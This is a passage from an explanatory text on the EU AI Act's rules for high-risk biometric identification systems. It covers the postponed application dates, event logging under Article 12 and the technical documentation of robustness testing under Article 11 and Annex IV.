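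Harmonised European standards should eventually supply the missing detail, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the requirements they cover. Following IEEE 3129 doesn't give a provider this legal presumption. The European Union cites the delay in producing the harmonised standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The requirements for the uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

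The requirements apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, and the same rule covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments don't specify whether retraining the embedding network counts as a significant change. Retraining can alter every score the system produces, so for testing purposes the old robustness results no longer apply, even if the change isn't legally significant.

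Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. This log helps to reconstruct what happened when the police stopped the wrong person, but it doesn't contain the seeds, attack settings or clean scores that another laboratory would need to repeat a robustness test.

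Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include the testing procedures, the data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and dated and signed test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The Act doesn't say how detailed a test log must be, so a provider could comply with a record that omits the random seeds or the exact loss. The run log described in the previous section would give an assessor much more to check.
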